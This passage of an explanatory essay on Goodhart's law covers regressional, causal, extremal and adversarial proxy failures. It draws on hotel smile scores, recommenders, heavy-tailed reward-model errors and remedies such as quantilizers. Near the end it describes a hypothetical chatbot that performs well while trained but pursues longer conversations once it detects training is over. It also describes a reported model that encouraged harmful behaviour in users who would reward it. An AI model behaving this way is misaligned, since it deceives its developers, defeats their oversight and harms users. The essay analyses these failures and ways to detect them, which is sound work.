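Suppose instead that the system changes the display. The hotel's software tells staff to lift the corners of their mouths, and everyone's score rises by 4. The straight-line rule predicts that the goal will rise by 1, but it doesn't rise at all, because lifting one's mouth doesn't make the work more enjoyable. An employee whose score was raised from 0 to 4 still has an expected goal of 0, not the 1 expected of someone who scored 4 without prompting. This causal failure can occur without extreme scores or dishonest employees.

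A system can also select and intervene at the same time. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) simulates a recommender whose user comes to prefer whatever it has shown him. His preference is a weighted average of a fixed preference and all the content he has seen. The designers' measure gives the fixed preference the weight of 50 items of content, but its true weight is 5. After 100 recommendations, past content therefore makes up 95% of his preference, instead of the 67% the designers expect.

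El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the recommender at random. The designers' measure of satisfaction had a 0.8 correlation with the true value. The version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the highest true value of any version was 56,539. The designers only selected among versions, but each version changed its user, and the measure did not accurately reflect that change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this simple simulation compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it does show that a high correlation across ordinary versions gives little assurance that the top-scoring version has a high true value.

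### When rare errors are enormous

The hotel model uses normally distributed errors, which are almost never enormous. With a standard deviation of 1, an error exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ cases. Very large errors are more common when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If that chance is 1/x³, for example, one error in a thousand exceeds 10.

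*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting items that score above a cut-off, where the score is the goal plus an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value of the selected items returns to the population average as the cut-off rises, because those items passed through huge errors, which carry no information about the goal. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value keeps rising with the cut-off.

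A similar result has been proved for training a language model with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while hardly drifting, because it only has to produce an output with an enormous error once in a while.

Suppose one output in a billion has an error of at least 1,000. If the model learns to produce such outputs 1% of the time, its average reward rises by at least about 10, with a drift of 0.15 nats. If errors of a million also exist, at one output in 10¹⁸, the model can get the same gain by producing them once in 100,000 outputs, with a drift of about 0.0003 nats. A penalty on drift this small would be negligible, and the model's outputs would be no better on average than before.

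The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would both keep growing as the penalty weakens, so the goal could improve too. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using up to 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 replies from a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random sequences. A search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous. Producing the best text from that search 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of drift for a gain of less than 0.03. However, they warn that their reassuring results require errors to be independent of the goal, which is probably not true of real reward models.

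El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two degrees of failure by the correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers. In a weak Goodhart effect, this correlation is close to zero and further selection is useless. In a strong one, it is negative, so the highest scorers tend to do worse on the goal than those just below them. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and errors are exponentially distributed, the expected value of the goal levels off as selection tightens. With power-law errors, which have heavier tails, it rises and then falls back to where it started.

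By one rule of thumb for the power-law case, a metric with a correlation of 0.99 could safely select the top 14%, but selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes small errors and gives no sensible answer for a correlation of 0.5, but it suggests that even a high correlation offers little protection against heavy tails.

Selection can also push the goal below its starting point if errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse outcomes have heavier-tailed errors, and strict enough selection makes the expected goal infinitely bad. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give an example in which the goal can't fall below zero and averages 1 before selection. A cut-off at ten times the smallest possible error reduces that average to roughly 0.01. If the error's tail is somewhat lighter, the average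 falls to about 0.001, so a lighter tail is not always safer when errors depend on the goal.

They also show that with normal distributions, the expected goal keeps rising whatever the dependence, provided that the goal varies more than the error does. They call this case "benign", though the correlation among top scorers still fades. The hotel's metric doesn't meet the condition, since its error has three times the goal's variance. By their formula, even without a heavy tail, a covariance of −1 between error and enjoyment would make selection useless, and a more negative one would make it harmful. The convenience stores' metric was harmful in this way.

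Whether heavy tails matter for an emotion metric depends partly on whether its scores are capped. A smile score that stops at 100 can't contain an error of a million, but some of Facebook's uncapped ranking scores were millions of times the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that a heavy-tailed metric can work extremely well if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. But a reader can hardly value one post millions of times as much as another, so most of the tail in Facebook's scores was probably error.

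### How well the cases fit

The evidence that people mainly manipulate the display is strongest in the company reports. The pupils' accounts are also consistent with this claim, but for staff it is still a prediction. Companies that test several drafts and publish the highest-scoring one would be exploiting noise instead, and nobody has measured how common this is.

For measuring systems, the over-optimization curves fit the sequence from regressional to extremal failure, and the wedding parties look like the extremal end. However, weak optimization doesn't always produce only a shortfall. Meta's assistant showed a causal failure, the misplaced goodbyes, at the lower heart weight, before the repetition that looks extremal.

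This agrees with the order in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which suggests that, roughly, regressional failure appears first as optimization increases, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. A system that only selects would skip the causal stage, but one that acts on people or trains a model can reach causal failure before its scores become extreme.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always end in failure. In Jaques and colleagues' experiment, a drawing program optimized for smiles made drawings that people preferred. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent moves through. They increased the pressure to maximize a proxy reward and tracked the true reward, which fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. That share depends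 on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it isn't an estimate for chatbots.

Their explanation is geometric. Imagine a walker in a fenced field who wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. At first, each step also takes him north. When he reaches a fence that runs east and slightly south, following it still takes him further towards the north-east, but it now moves him south. This can happen without anyone cheating him or any change in the compass. A more accurate compass makes it less likely, and a longer walk makes it more likely because he meets more fences.

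### When faking serves the goal

The hotel model treats faked smiles as pure error, which is right if the goal is to know how staff feel. If the goal is to please guests, a faked smile may help. Suppose each faked point pleases guests half as much as a point of real enjoyment. The goal is then G + F/2. With the same independent faking as before, the smile count's correlation with enjoyment falls from 0.5 to 0.33, but its correlation with this new goal is 0.78, so it is still a good guide to which staff please guests.

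Frankel and Kartik make the same exception more generally. Their advice to rely less on manipulable data can reverse if the decision-maker cares enough about the ability to game the measure. A receptionist who can smile convincingly after a bad night has a skill the hotel is paying for. Her response to the incentive helps the hotel, so the adversarial label no longer fits.

How much a faked smile is really worth depends on the display, as the studies of shoe shops and of intense emotion suggested.

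### Two optimizers at once

In the news feeds, authors wrote to rank higher while Facebook revised the ranking weights. In Frankel and Kartik's model, such a process can stabilize without reaching a good result.

In their example, natural actions and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Before the platform uses the data, they reveal natural actions perfectly, so it gives them a weight of 1. People then start gaming, which lowers the best weight to 0.5. At that weight people game less, so the data become more informative and the best weight rises to 0.8. If the platform keeps refitting and people keep adjusting, the weight goes to 0.61, then 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68, where neither side has a reason to change but the data still contain gaming.

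Real feeds are more complicated, because ranking also changes readers, and this makes it hard to say which failure dominates.

### A model that learns how developers score it

A trained model is usually part of the measuring system, and its failures come from the reward its developers chose. Demski and Garrabrant describe how it could also become an adversary. Training searches a huge range of possible models for one that scores well. If the range is rich enough, it may include models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Training would keep such a model as long as its objective led to high scores, even if that objective differed from the developers' goal.

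Suppose a chatbot's objective is to keep people talking, and developers reward it for replies that make users happy. In training, replies that do one mostly do the other. If the chatbot comes to understand that developers will alter it when it scores badly, it has a reason to score well during training and pursue longer conversations once it can tell that training is over. Its high training score would then be a poor guide to its later behavior. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the chatbot would behave well on that too.

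This argument is theoretical, and none of the eight cases demonstrates it. Williams and colleagues' experiment comes closest: a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in simulated users who would reward it. To do this, the model must recognise whom it is talking to, but it doesn't need a plan that extends beyond the conversation. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that adversarial failure is especially hard to observe in advance. An adversary doesn't want to reveal itself during a test, and one that arises from training won't appear until training is powerful enough to produce it.

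### Testing for each failure

To identify a regressional failure, the hotel can test the people it selected on a second measure whose errors are independent of the first. In the model, the top 10% average 3.51 on the smile score but would average only 0.88 on a similar, independent score, so they keep a quarter of their lead. If faking with a variance of 5 then affects the smile score but not the second measure, they keep only a ninth. A lead that has always shrunk by the same fraction suggests ordinary noise, while one that starts shrinking by a larger fraction suggests another problem.

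The second measure is also a remedy. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests optimizing one proxy and using the other to estimate the result. Alternatively, the hotel could select on the average of the two, which would raise the correlation with enjoyment from 0.5 to 0.63 and the average enjoyment of those hired from 0.88 to 1.11. But it can't use the same measure to both select people and estimate their enjoyment, because selecting on a score also selects its errors. Measures with independent errors are also hard to find. A second camera would record the same reserved face, and if the two measures shared half of their error variance, their average would have a correlation with enjoyment of only 0.55.

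A causal failure can be detected by comparing high scores that the system found with high scores that it produced. A supermarket could choose stores at random for smile training, then check whether customer satisfaction rose as much as the ordinary relation between smiles and satisfaction predicts. If smiles rise and satisfaction doesn't, the failure is causal. The simplest remedy is to select for high scores instead of trying to raise them, but a school can't replace its pupils with more attentive ones. It would have to identify and change something that causes learning. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, separate three causal structures, including a hidden common cause, and find that ignoring such a structure can itself make the metric diverge from the goal.

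An extremal failure should appear when developers vary the pressure and measure the goal at each level. Meta did part of this by training with three heart weights. In the bent-curve example, raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 0.22 to the expected goal, the next point adds 0.16 and the next 0.09. A developer who saw these gains shrinking would have reason to stop near 4. Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in their setting. But stopping too early loses some of the possible gain, and a developer needs some idea of how far the proxy might diverge from the goal.

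Another remedy is a quantilizer, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as a way to optimize a little but not too much. It takes options from a trusted source, keeps the top fraction f by score, and picks one of those at random. If the score overestimates the goal by at most c on average across the trusted source, it overestimates the chosen options by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.05, choosing from the top 10% limits the expected overestimate to 0.5, and choosing from the top 1% limits it to 5. In the bent-curve example, a random choice from the top 10% has an expected goal value of 0.47, close to the peak, however many options there are. Always taking the highest-scoring of 30,000 options would give a goal value of about zero.

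Demski and Garrabrant see several difficulties: someone has to supply the trusted source, someone has to estimate c, and lowering f seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Comparing people who know the metric with similar people who don't can reveal an adversarial failure. An employer could tell staff in randomly chosen branches which words its software counts and see whether their scores rise without any improvement in customers' ratings. The publication of the finance word list was a natural experiment of this kind. The comparison needs customers' ratings because scores alone can mislead if informed staff make a sincere effort. It can also mislead if informed staff tell colleagues in other branches.

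Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the metric secret an unreliable remedy. Information leaks, and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. Regulations may also require openness.

Frankel and Kartik's alternative is to publish the rule but commit to giving the data less weight than seems best. In their example, the weight that settles at 0.68 gives an average squared error of 0.32. A weight of 0.59 reduces gaming enough to lower the error to 0.29. Using the data at full weight gives an error of at least 1, no better than ignoring them. The gain is modest, and the commitment is hard to keep because at a weight of 0.59 the data look good enough to justify 0.74. A decision-maker who raises the weight in response will get more gaming. A fund that underused its sentiment scores would also lose trades to rivals who did not.

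Neither remedy is easy to apply to a trained model. Developers can test whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is scoring it, perhaps by simulating the end of training many times. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that such tests would be reliable, because a capable model might detect the real end of training. Secrecy offers less protection than it does with people, because even if developers hide the reward model's code, each round of training still moves the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly.
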